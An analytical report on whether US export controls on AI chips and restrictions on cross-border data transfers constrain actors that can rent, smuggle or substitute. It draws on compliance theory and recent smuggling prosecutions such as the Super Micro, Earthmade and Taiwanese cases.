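# Whether restrictions on cross-border access to compute and data constrain actors that can go around them

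## What the restrictions cover and what counts as going around them

States have long required licences to export goods that have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to keep the best ones from China. Several governments, including those of the United States and China, also restrict bulk transfers of personal data abroad. Both kinds of restriction aim to keep a resource from a foreign state or company, the restricted actor. Whether they work depends a good deal on the restricted actor's alternatives. For instance, it may be able to rent the resource instead of buying it, or build its own.

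### Chips, computing power and data

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a chip as generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. The chips that matter most for AI are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images on screens and researchers took up for AI around 2010 to 2012. "Compute" means the computing power that such chips supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats compute as one of three technical inputs to an AI system, along with data and algorithms.

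A developer needs compute at two stages. In training, a program runs vast amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training takes more compute than any other part of development and often uses thousands of chips working together in one data centre. In deployment, the developer or its customers run the finished model, usually in many copies at once, and each copy uses chips for as long as it runs.

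The amount of compute matters because the general performance of large models has risen predictably with it. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that training compute for the leading systems has doubled about every six months and grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. A company with a few hundred advanced chips can therefore do useful work and still be far behind the leading developers. But some dangerous specialised systems, including military ones, need little compute, and Sastry and colleagues accept that governments will probably need other tools for those.

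American rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American designer Nvidia, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists its TPP as 15,832, which is 1,979 × 8. The newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000. The measure is useful for setting limits because regulators can add up the TPP of all the chips in a data centre.

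Governments have focused on hardware because it is the input they can most easily withhold. Anyone who has data, algorithms or trained models can share a copy and keep the original. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues stress that a few firms dominate several steps in making them. A state with influence over those firms can stop a buyer from getting chips.

That argument is sound for chips as physical objects but weaker for compute, since an engineer in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia over an ordinary network connection. Ansari similarly notes that the American controls rest on the assumption that someone can check who uses a chip after its sale and can stop restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power, but do not provide the means to do either.

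The security case for the restrictions is based on how the compute could be used. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls on civilian goods with military uses. When it announced the first chip rules, BIS said that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons of mass destruction and other advanced military systems, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. Four years later, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also listed cyber-espionage, algorithm theft and disinformation.

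The restrictions also have an economic aim. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the long-run effort as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute for frontier models, the most capable of their time, for civilian as well as military use. A control might serve the economic aim but not the military one, for example if it considerably slows a commercial laboratory but makes no difference to a weapons designer who needs only a few chips.

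Personal data raise a different worry. Location histories or medical records for millions of people could let a foreign intelligence service identify soldiers and officials, track their movements and learn which of them are ill or in debt, though a single person's records seldom matter to a government. Large datasets are also used to train AI. A cross-border transfer takes place when the holder sends data abroad or lets someone abroad read them where they are stored. A government that regrets a transfer can do little about it, because it cannot recall a copy, whereas it can at least refuse a chip buyer the next shipment.

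### Whose rule it is

American export controls require a seller to apply to BIS for a licence before shipping a listed item to a listed destination or customer. BIS decides under a stated policy that may favour approval or refusal. For advanced chips bound for China, BIS (2023) adopted a presumption of denial. The licence requirement also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another, transfers within a foreign country, and some goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

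The licence requirement also follows corporate ownership. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that sellers need a licence to supply any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, even if the company itself is somewhere else. Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. Although the rules reach companies in other countries, they are US law, and the US government can suspend them on its own.

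Other instruments require agreement between governments. In a multilateral regime, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, governments agree on a list of items, and each controls them under its own law. In a treaty, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they accept obligations under international law. The international proposals for AI compute that Ansari reviewed in April 2026 were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

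Voluntary commitments have no legal force. For example, AI developers let Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release, though no statute requires it. A company may also decide whom to serve. Nvidia put one customer, the Singapore-based data-centre company Megaspeed, on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a US government statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

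A collective norm is a standard of conduct that several states or companies hold each other to, whether or not it is law. Treaties and multilateral regimes qualify, as do voluntary commitments that several parties make and criticize each other for breaking. One company's promise to one government does not qualify, nor does a company's private list of customers it refuses to serve.

American chip law is a harder case. Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher whom Ansari quotes, sees it as the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime. His view has some support in the case of chipmaking machines, since Japan and the Netherlands have their own restrictions. The United States apparently tried to match these in 2023, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). But ETV Bharat describes a bill before the US Senate that would compel allies such as these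 two to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, which would seem unnecessary if the allies already held the norm themselves. BIS wrote in 2023 that it shared industry's concerns about unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage.

China rejects the restrictions altogether. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* quotes its Foreign Ministry accusing the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". This objection doesn't settle whether supplier states share a norm against such sales, because they can hold each other to a norm that the buyer refuses to recognise. A better test is whether other suppliers would keep refusing sales if the United States stopped asking them to. The American record doesn't show whether they would, so it is mainly evidence about the force of one state's law.

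### The sequence of United States chip rules

The rules have changed often enough that any claim about what was legal needs a date.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS releases the first controls on advanced AI chips for China |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS releases a second, wider round, in effect from 17 November 2023 |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework |
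| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS issues guidance on companies with headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau |
| 19 November 2026 | The remote-access rule takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

BIS has also loosened some restrictions. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under a recent executive order, BIS now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI.

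### Avoidance, evasion and substitution

Avoidance means reaching the restricted result by means that the rules allow. The standard example is remote access, in which a customer rents computing power on chips in someone else's data centre and never possesses them. After the 2023 rule, a company headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips but, according to National Law Review, appeared free to rent time on the same chips in a neighbouring country. Earlier BIS advice had seemed to permit this. In a passage quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency reasoned that a provider of computing capacity sends the user no goods, software or technology, and so supplies a service that the export regulations do not cover.

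Evasion means getting the restricted result by breaking the rules, usually with concealment. It typically takes the form of diversion, in which a buyer declares a permitted destination or user and then sends the goods to a forbidden one. ETV Bharat reports that US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, though this has not been publicly confirmed. Megaspeed also rented out computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, so it may have taken part in both lawful and unlawful trade.

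Substitution means getting the capability from something other than the restricted resource. For example, a Chinese developer might train its model on Ascend chips, designed by the Chinese company Huawei, instead of American chips. The restriction has then worked in the narrow sense that the American chips never reached the restricted actor, but how much it constrains that actor depends on how good the replacement is.

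Substituting Chinese chips for restricted ones may also violate US law. In May 2025, BIS warned that using advanced chips designed in China, including the Ascend line, "risks violating" US export regulations (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). A Chinese company could therefore break US law by using a Chinese chip, even if it complies with all Chinese laws.

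A rule can fail in its purpose even when everyone obeys it. The October 2022 chip thresholds covered both a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Within months, Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links but nearly the same computing power, and sold them legally in China. So Chinese developers went on buying much of the training power that BIS had set out to deny them.

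In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed criterion with performance density, a measure of computing power per unit of chip area. It also required sellers to notify it of certain chips in a "gray zone" just below the new limits. These chips meet the limits but, according to Mondaq, still "contravene the original intention of the rule".

Renting compute can also comply with the restrictions while defeating their purpose. If the worry is that a Chinese company will train a model with military uses, the finished model is the same whether the chips were in Guizhou or Malaysia. Michael Lawler, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, told Congress that the physical controls did not apply to remote access and that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them, ETV Bharat reports.

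Conduct that seemed to be lawful avoidance can also be treated later as evasion. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in China, always covered chips that such an entity used through rental. National Law Review treats this as a retroactive prohibition that will surprise many companies, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new statutory authority to regulate such rentals, which makes it hard to accept the agency's current reading as the obvious one.

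A similar dispute concerns whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms needed a licence for their purchases. Quartz (2026) attributes the apparent loophole to the May 2025 decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but a BIS spokesperson said the licence requirement had been in place since 2023.

When BIS (2026) announced the remote-access rule, it promised that companies could no longer "circumvent" existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. That word can describe both lawful and unlawful conduct. The difference may matter little to the restricted actor, which had the computing power either way, but it determines which remedy the government needs. More inspectors and heavier fines cannot close a route that the rules leave open. That takes a new rule, which does little to stop smugglers who were already ignoring the old one.

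## When a restriction constrains an actor that has another route

A rule that closes one route hurts a restricted actor only if the remaining routes cost more per unit or supply fewer units. A company that can rent all the chips it used to buy has lost little, but if its only alternative is a smuggler with thirty chips to sell, it has lost nearly all its supply.

### A model of cost and quantity

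The cost of one unit of computing power by a given route is its price plus the expected cost of getting caught:

unit cost = c + p(F + R)

Here c is the price and p is the chance that somebody catches and punishes the actor. F is the legal penalty and R is the loss of reputation and future supply, both counted per unit. On a lawful route F is zero, though R may not be, since a supplier can drop a politically embarrassing customer. Sometimes a smuggler takes on the legal risk for the buyer and charges more for it. In that case c already includes the risk, and an analyst who also put it in F would count it twice.

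If a unit of compute or data is equally useful whichever route it comes through, the actor does best to take all it can from the cheapest route, then from the next cheapest. It stops when it has enough, or when the next unit costs more than it is worth.

Suppose an actor wants 10,000 units of computing power a year. They would cost 1.0 each if bought directly from suppliers, but a restriction forbids this. The actor can still rent up to 4,000 units at 1.2 each. Smugglers can divert up to 3,000 at 1.8, including the expected penalties, and domestic producers can make up to 5,000 at 2.0. So the actor rents 4,000 units for 4,800, buys 3,000 diverted units for 5,400 and buys the last 3,000 from domestic producers for 6,000. It pays 16,200 instead of 10,000, or 62% more, but gets all the computing power it wanted.

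Now suppose that the restricting state also closes the rental route. Smugglers and domestic producers together can supply only 8,000 of the 10,000 units the actor needs. The restriction had only raised the actor's costs, but now it leaves the actor 2,000 units short, however much it is willing to pay.

This result depends heavily on the quantity limits. If domestic producers could make 7,000 units instead of 5,000, the actor could still get all 10,000 units after the rental route closed. Its bill would rise to 19,400, nearly twice the original cost, but a rich enough government might pay it. If the actor could rent without limit, it would rent all 10,000 units for 12,000, and the restriction would mostly have moved the chips to another country.

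A restriction may also only delay an actor. At 8,000 units a year, the actor would have its 10,000 units after fifteen months instead of twelve. Three months may not matter to a weather service, but by Ansari's figure, the training compute of the leading AI systems doubles about every six months, so it would grow by about 40% in that time. If an actor's needs grow faster than the supply from its routes, it will never catch up.

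Higher penalties can reduce smuggling without reducing the compute an actor obtains. Suppose diverted units cost 1.8 each because smugglers charge 1.5 and there is a one-in-ten chance of losing 3 per unit in fines and future supply. If the state doubles the penalties, the cost rises to 2.1 and domestic chips become the better buy. The actor now rents 4,000 units, buys 5,000 domestic ones and needs only 1,000 from smugglers. An enforcement agency could fairly call this two-thirds drop in smuggling a success, but the actor still has its 10,000 units, and its costs have risen by about 4%.

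If the rental route is closed as well, even the doubled penalty has no effect on smuggling. The actor has already bought every domestic chip, so it will keep buying diverted ones as long as they are worth more to it than 2.1. If a unit is worth 2.5 and the chance of punishment is one in ten, F + R would have to exceed 10 to stop the purchases, whereas a little over 5 was enough to make the actor prefer a domestic chip when it could get one. Closing lawful routes therefore makes unlawful ones more attractive, so higher penalties are needed to deter their use.

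The same reasoning applies when a route's legal status changes. The remote-access rule that takes effect in November 2026 penalizes rentals that many companies had treated as lawful. The penalty makes renting riskier, but it reduces the amount rented only if providers turn customers away or customers decide the risk isn't worth it.

### Leakage

Leakage is the share of a restricted flow that reaches the restricted actor by other routes. In the example, the restricted flow is the 10,000 units that foreign suppliers would have sold directly. When the actor can rent, it still gets 7,000 units of foreign computing power, so leakage is 70%. Domestic chips don't count toward leakage because they were never part of the restricted flow.

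| Invented case | Rented | Diverted | Domestic | Total units | Total cost | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting open | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 16,200 | 70% |
| Renting open, penalties doubled | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 16,900 | 50% |
| Renting closed | 0 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 15,400 | 30% |

Doubling the penalties cuts leakage from 70% to 50%, but the actor still ends up with as many units. Low leakage is therefore poor evidence that a restriction constrains an actor with a good substitute. An actor with no domestic industry would be 3,000 units short even with 70% leakage, and that shortfall might be enough to satisfy the state that imposed the restriction.

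Leakage is also hard to measure. Smugglers hide what they sell, and nobody observes what the actor would have bought without the restriction. An analyst might estimate that demand from the previous year's sales, but this would overstate leakage in a fast-growing market. If the previous year's sales were 5,000 units, the 7,000 units that got through would give a leakage of 140%.

How much leakage a state can tolerate depends on what it is trying to prevent. A weapons laboratory that needs only 500 units can still get them when renting is closed, because smugglers can supply six times that many. The laboratory pays 900 instead of 500, but a restriction with 30% leakage has almost completely failed to stop it.

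*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) suggests that a treaty regime needs only an acceptable level of compliance, just as most American communities seem comfortable with motorway traffic that averages perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit. It also mentions that full compliance with the whaling convention's quotas was useless, because the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

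### What compliance proves

States seem to keep most of their agreements, and scholars have argued for decades about why. Chayes and Chayes are the best-known defenders of what their critics call the managerial account. They don't claim to have measured compliance and doubt that anyone could, since it is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Their working assumption is that states generally tend to comply, and they give reasons for finding it plausible.

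A state may follow a restriction it could get around because reconsidering a policy takes officials' time, so a bureaucracy tends to follow a rule once it has one. States can also refuse to sign treaties that go against their interests, and years of negotiation influence what their officials take those interests to be. Governments also feel obliged to keep their word, or at least behave as if they do. The effort they put into the wording of treaties suggests that they expect treaties to restrict states.

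On this account, most lapses are not deliberate. The text may be ambiguous, the state may be unable to do what it promised, or the change may take time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it covers. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help, so fining them would have achieved little.

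A government can also sincerely accept an export-control norm and still lack the capacity to stop its own companies from selling. Nuclear supplier states had agreed not to sell sensitive technology to countries without nuclear weapons, but UN inspectors in Iraq found that its weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany. Chayes and Chayes note that the will and ability to control exports were presumably "at their highest" in those countries. In the cost model, this failure means that p was too low.

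But most of the managerial reasons for expecting compliance depend on consent, and China never consented to the American chip rules. Those reasons might explain why Japan or the Netherlands would keep restrictions they adopted themselves, but not why a restricted actor would leave an easier route unused.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school-board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%, hears no more mistakes at the concerts than in a neighbouring district, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states choose what they promise, so high compliance may only show that they promised little.

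On this enforcement account, the important feature of an agreement is its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues give the example of two states that each start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. The punishment for cheating is a return to high tariffs for some number of periods. Two periods are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

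In general, for a punishment to deter cheating, the cheater must lose at least as much from it as it gains by cheating, whether or not that loss matches the harm to the victim. The same condition applies to deterring evasion in the cost model, where the actor smuggles if its gain per unit exceeds p(F + R).

Past arms treaties give this account some support. SALT II, a US-Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed their numbers to rise by 50 to 70%, so complying with it was not very difficult. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set real limits on warships, and Japan broke them systematically; its battleship Yamato was 95% heavier than announced.

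Oil tankers are a more useful comparison for anyone designing a restriction. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then required ships to carry separate ballast tanks. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but nearly all owners installed them. Inspectors could refuse entry to a ship without the right certificate or detain it, and one day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Violators were therefore more likely to be caught, and getting caught cost them more. Tankers also have to call at ports, so their owners had no other route, whereas a chip buyer may have several.

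The treaties that reduced nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War are awkward cases for the enforcement account, because they made deep cuts without provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts look deep only when compared with what the Soviet system would have done, and that system no longer existed. The reply is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to refute, since almost any deep, unenforced agreement might turn out to be shallow when compared with a suitable counterfactual.

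The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk fits either account. The United States complained that the radar's location violated the treaty limiting missile defences. Neither side left the treaty, and after years of argument the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. This looks like successful persuasion, but the United States had also linked progress on future arms agreements to the dispute, and losing those agreements would be a penalty of the kind R represents.

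Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Such changes can also undermine cooperation, and they thought the nuclear non-proliferation regime was weakening because nuclear weapons had become relatively cheaper. A restriction on chips could similarly become less effective as domestic chips improve, even if nobody breaks a rule.

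### Constraining and screening

Even a demanding agreement may attract mainly states that would have complied anyway. The best-known attempt to test for this involves Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept it commit not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions such as imports and interest. The commitment is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF seldom punishes violations.

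Using data on 133 countries, Simmons (2000) compared IMF members that had accepted Article VIII with members that had not in *International Law and State Behavior*. She controlled for economic growth, the balance of payments and other conditions that lead governments to restrict payments. A year after an otherwise average country last had restrictions, the estimated probability that it would have them was 87% if it had not accepted Article VIII and 69% if it had. The difference was largest two years after the last restrictions, at about 27 percentage points, and had almost disappeared by the sixth year.

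Simmons attributes the effect to investors and traders, who take their business elsewhere when a government breaks its commitment. The IMF seems an unlikely enforcer, since countries that borrowed from it were more likely to have restrictions. Governments were also more likely to break the commitment when others in their region did so. If chip suppliers behave the same way, R depends partly on how many others are already selling, and each supplier that gives up a restriction makes it easier for the next to do so.

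von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, analysed the same data and came to a very different conclusion. If sick people choose to take a drug and healthy people choose not to, a comparison of their health reveals little about the drug. Article VIII has the same problem, because the IMF generally urges members to accept it only after they have removed most of their restrictions. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, and the fall began about four years before they signed. In those years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed.

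Some causes of good behaviour, such as a government's belief in open markets, also cannot be measured directly. Von Stein therefore modelled states' decisions to sign and to restrict payments together, to allow for hidden causes of both. She found that the unmeasured conditions that made states sign also made them considerably less likely to restrict payments. Once she allowed for these conditions, the legal commitment itself appeared to have little effect.

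Von Stein finds it unlikely that governments removed their restrictions early because they wanted to sign and build a good reputation, which would mean the treaty had its effect before the signature. This is partly because restrictions became more common again after the year of signature, which governments protecting a reputation would be expected to avoid. Her argument is persuasive for Article VIII but weaker for treaties in general, since few organisations check applicants so carefully and then do so little to punish violators.

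The warning about selection does apply to restrictions on compute. A coalition of countries that make no advanced chips could promise not to sell them to China and comply perfectly without keeping chips from anyone.

### What would show that a norm binds

von Stein states the test for a treaty as a counterfactual. If it constrains states, then a state that signed would have complied less had it not signed, or a state that did not sign would have complied more had it done so. A cross-border restriction needs two such comparisons, because suppliers and the restricted actor may respond differently. One comparison is between what suppliers sold and what they would have sold without the norm. The other is between the capability that the restricted actor has and the capability that it would have had.

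A restriction can constrain a seller more than its buyers. The October 2022 thresholds clearly constrained Nvidia, which designed the A800 and H800 to satisfy them, but constrained the Chinese developers who bought those chips much less.

A supplier's refusal to sell is evidence of a collective norm only if the supplier would not have faced an American penalty for selling. The evidence would be stronger if the supplier had made such sales before it accepted the norm, since that would help answer the objection that only suppliers already unwilling to sell had accepted it.

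An analyst might compare the restricted actor's chip purchases before and after the restriction with those of similar companies in a country that faces none. Diversion distorts this comparison. If a firm in the unrestricted country buys 1,000 chips and sends them to the restricted one, the records overstate purchases in the first country by 1,000 and understate them in the second by the same number, so the restriction looks more effective than it is. Prices are less vulnerable to this problem. If forbidden chips sell for twice the normal price inside the restricted country, buyers there are having trouble getting them, whereas a 5% premium would suggest that the restriction is only a minor added expense. But prices don't show how many chips get through, so an analyst needs both purchase and price data.

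The answer may also change over time, because a restriction gives the actor a reason to invest in its other routes. In the invented example, increasing domestic capacity from 5,000 to 7,000 units ended the shortage. If that increase took five years, an analyst would find in the first year that the restriction denied the actor a fifth of its computing power, and in the fifth year only that the actor was paying more for it.

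## Getting restricted chips through affiliates and smuggling

A Chinese company that cannot get a licence for American chips can have a foreign subsidiary order them, or it can buy chips that someone has diverted by lying about their destination. The subsidiary can order in its own name, pay the normal price and keep the servers in Malaysia or Singapore, and engineers in China can use them over a network. Diverted chips usually end up in China.

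### Buying through a foreign subsidiary

A rule based only on a shipment's destination doesn't stop a Chinese company's branch in Singapore from buying chips there. The licence requirement for buyers with a headquarters or parent company in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, in force since 17 November 2023, was meant to close that gap.

This requirement came into doubt because it had been moved within the regulations. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips from the provisions on buyers to a new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new compliance requirements. The older requirement for Chinese-owned buyers was now in a section that BIS had said it would largely not enforce, so sellers began to ask whether it still applied.

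BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied to buyers with a parent in the listed countries. The agency reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so its promise not to enforce that rule covered only sales to buyers without such a parent. This reading is sensible, but BIS took a year to give it, and in the meantime a seller could read the regulations as not imposing the requirement.

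The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports that some US officials fear Chinese firms used that year to legally buy servers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries. The article gives Alibaba as an example of a company that could have done this in most countries outside China, but doesn't show that it did. On 2 June 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of letting the best American chips reach Chinese companies through outdated rules.

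If BIS is right about the law, unlicensed sales to these subsidiaries were always violations. But its guidance lets bona fide data-centre operators that otherwise follow the regulations keep using, storing and servicing the chips they have "until further notice". A subsidiary that took delivery in late 2025 may therefore still have its computing power. The chance of punishment in 2025 was close to zero, so a chip bought through a subsidiary cost the company little more than one bought directly.

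The number of chips obtained through affiliates is unknown. Sellers would have recorded these orders as ordinary sales to Singapore or Malaysia, and only someone who traced the buyer's ownership would have noticed anything unusual. Affiliates could have obtained more chips than smugglers that year, because they did not need to hide their purchases and were limited mainly by how many chips suppliers could deliver and data centres could house.

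The guidance should stop a law-abiding seller from supplying a subsidiary that discloses its Chinese parent. It does less to stop sales to one that hides its parent behind other companies. Buying this way is evasion, and it works much like the smuggling cases.

### Why the paperwork does not reveal the buyer

Many chips change hands several times before they are used. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them and others to server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, which install them in complete machines. Some customers buy from these builders, and others buy through distributors and resellers. There are only a few major distributors, but there are many small resellers around the world.

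A smuggling network needs only one company in the supply chain to misstate who the customer is. In several of the public cases, that company was a front in a permitted country that claimed it would use the servers itself and then sent them on. The server builder had an order, a payment and a signed statement from a customer that appeared lawful.

Documents can fail to expose smuggling because they are forged, but genuine papers can mislead too. A packing list that shows servers going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur may be accurate but cover only one leg of the journey. A different company in a different country prepares the papers for the next leg. To trace a chip all the way, an investigator would need the records of every company that had owned it, including foreign companies unwilling to help.

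Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing every chip in this way isn't feasible. They rate the effectiveness of document checks as low and expect them to catch only smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. The export filings that BIS already holds add up past shipments but don't show what is in a building today. BIS generally doesn't require companies to keep inventory logs, except for one class of approved data centres.

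### Super Micro

The largest American prosecution involves people connected to Super Micro, a California server builder. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

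Prosecutors allege that the three had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use and then send them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically allege in the indictment that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount diverted.

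The indictment also alleges that the group filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to show inspectors. These were non-working copies of machines that had already gone to China. The manufacturer's own auditors inspected the servers in August 2025, and the group later used some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Sun staged them in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce officer about them, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

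The thousands of fake servers may have cost little compared with the smuggled ones. Judging by one order in the Earthmade case, a server with Nvidia's H100 chips cost roughly $280,000. Even if each dummy cost $5,000 to make, it would have added less than 2% to the price of the server it replaced. An inspection that a smuggler can defeat at so small an added cost does little to change which route is cheapest.

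Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's (2026) *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a diversion scheme existed, but it doesn't establish what the other two did or confirm every sum in the indictment.

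Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. The company has cut ties with all three men and said in August that an independent review found that its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme.

### Earthmade Computer

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small technology company near Los Angeles. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the Justice Department accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send more than $300 million worth of export-controlled servers to China. He faces one count each of smuggling, conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to launder money. No court has yet tested the allegations.

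The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) summarises a detailed example from the indictment. A purchase order to an American manufacturer covered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. If that email is genuine, someone in the host country's government learned of the diversion.

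The newspaper does not date the email, so it is unclear how long before the arrest it was sent. At the time, the Commerce Department required no licence to ship such servers to Malaysia or Singapore, so an exporter who named a Malaysian customer did not have to submit an application that an official might have questioned. BIS has since added a licence requirement for those two countries and three others.

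The alleged buyer is also unusual, because the FBI says Lui sold to the Chinese government. Much of the argument for the restrictions is about military and intelligence use, so a sale to the state would matter more than a sale of the same number of chips to an online retailer. The public accounts don't specify which part of the government received the servers or what it did with them.

### The Taiwanese prosecutions

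Taiwan makes most of the servers' key parts and has begun to prosecute diversion under its own laws. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung brought charges in a case involving 130 servers with B300 chips, a recent Nvidia model.

*Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (ABC News, 2026) reports nine defendants, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, whereas *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports eight. The counts likely differ because the ninth person faces a separate accusation. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that eight people are charged with breach of trust and document forgery, while the ninth is accused of siphoning money from a distributor.

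The group allegedly produced documents stating that the servers would stay in Taiwan. Seventy-four of them left by way of China, Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong, and customs officers stopped the other 56 (43%), which the exporters had declared for Japan. This percentage doesn't show how likely smugglers are to get caught in general, because indictments don't include shipments that nobody noticed.

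The case is some evidence that enforcement doesn't depend entirely on American agents. It is weaker evidence of a collective norm, since forgery and breach of trust are crimes in Taiwan regardless of its government's policy on selling chips to China.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company on Nvidia's "no sell" list, is the most prominent case without charges. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police checked its premises and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments made this timeline public on 16 November 2026. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* points out that their statement announced no charges against the company or Huang. None appear to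 have followed by 22 November.

Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps further, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). NDTV Profit's *'Probe Began In 2024': US Shares Megaspeed Timeline* reports that police found too little evidence to charge Huang over the declarations but warned her for giving inaccurate information that understated her role. Police are still investigating the company and six other people. Malaysia is also investigating whether chips left the country.

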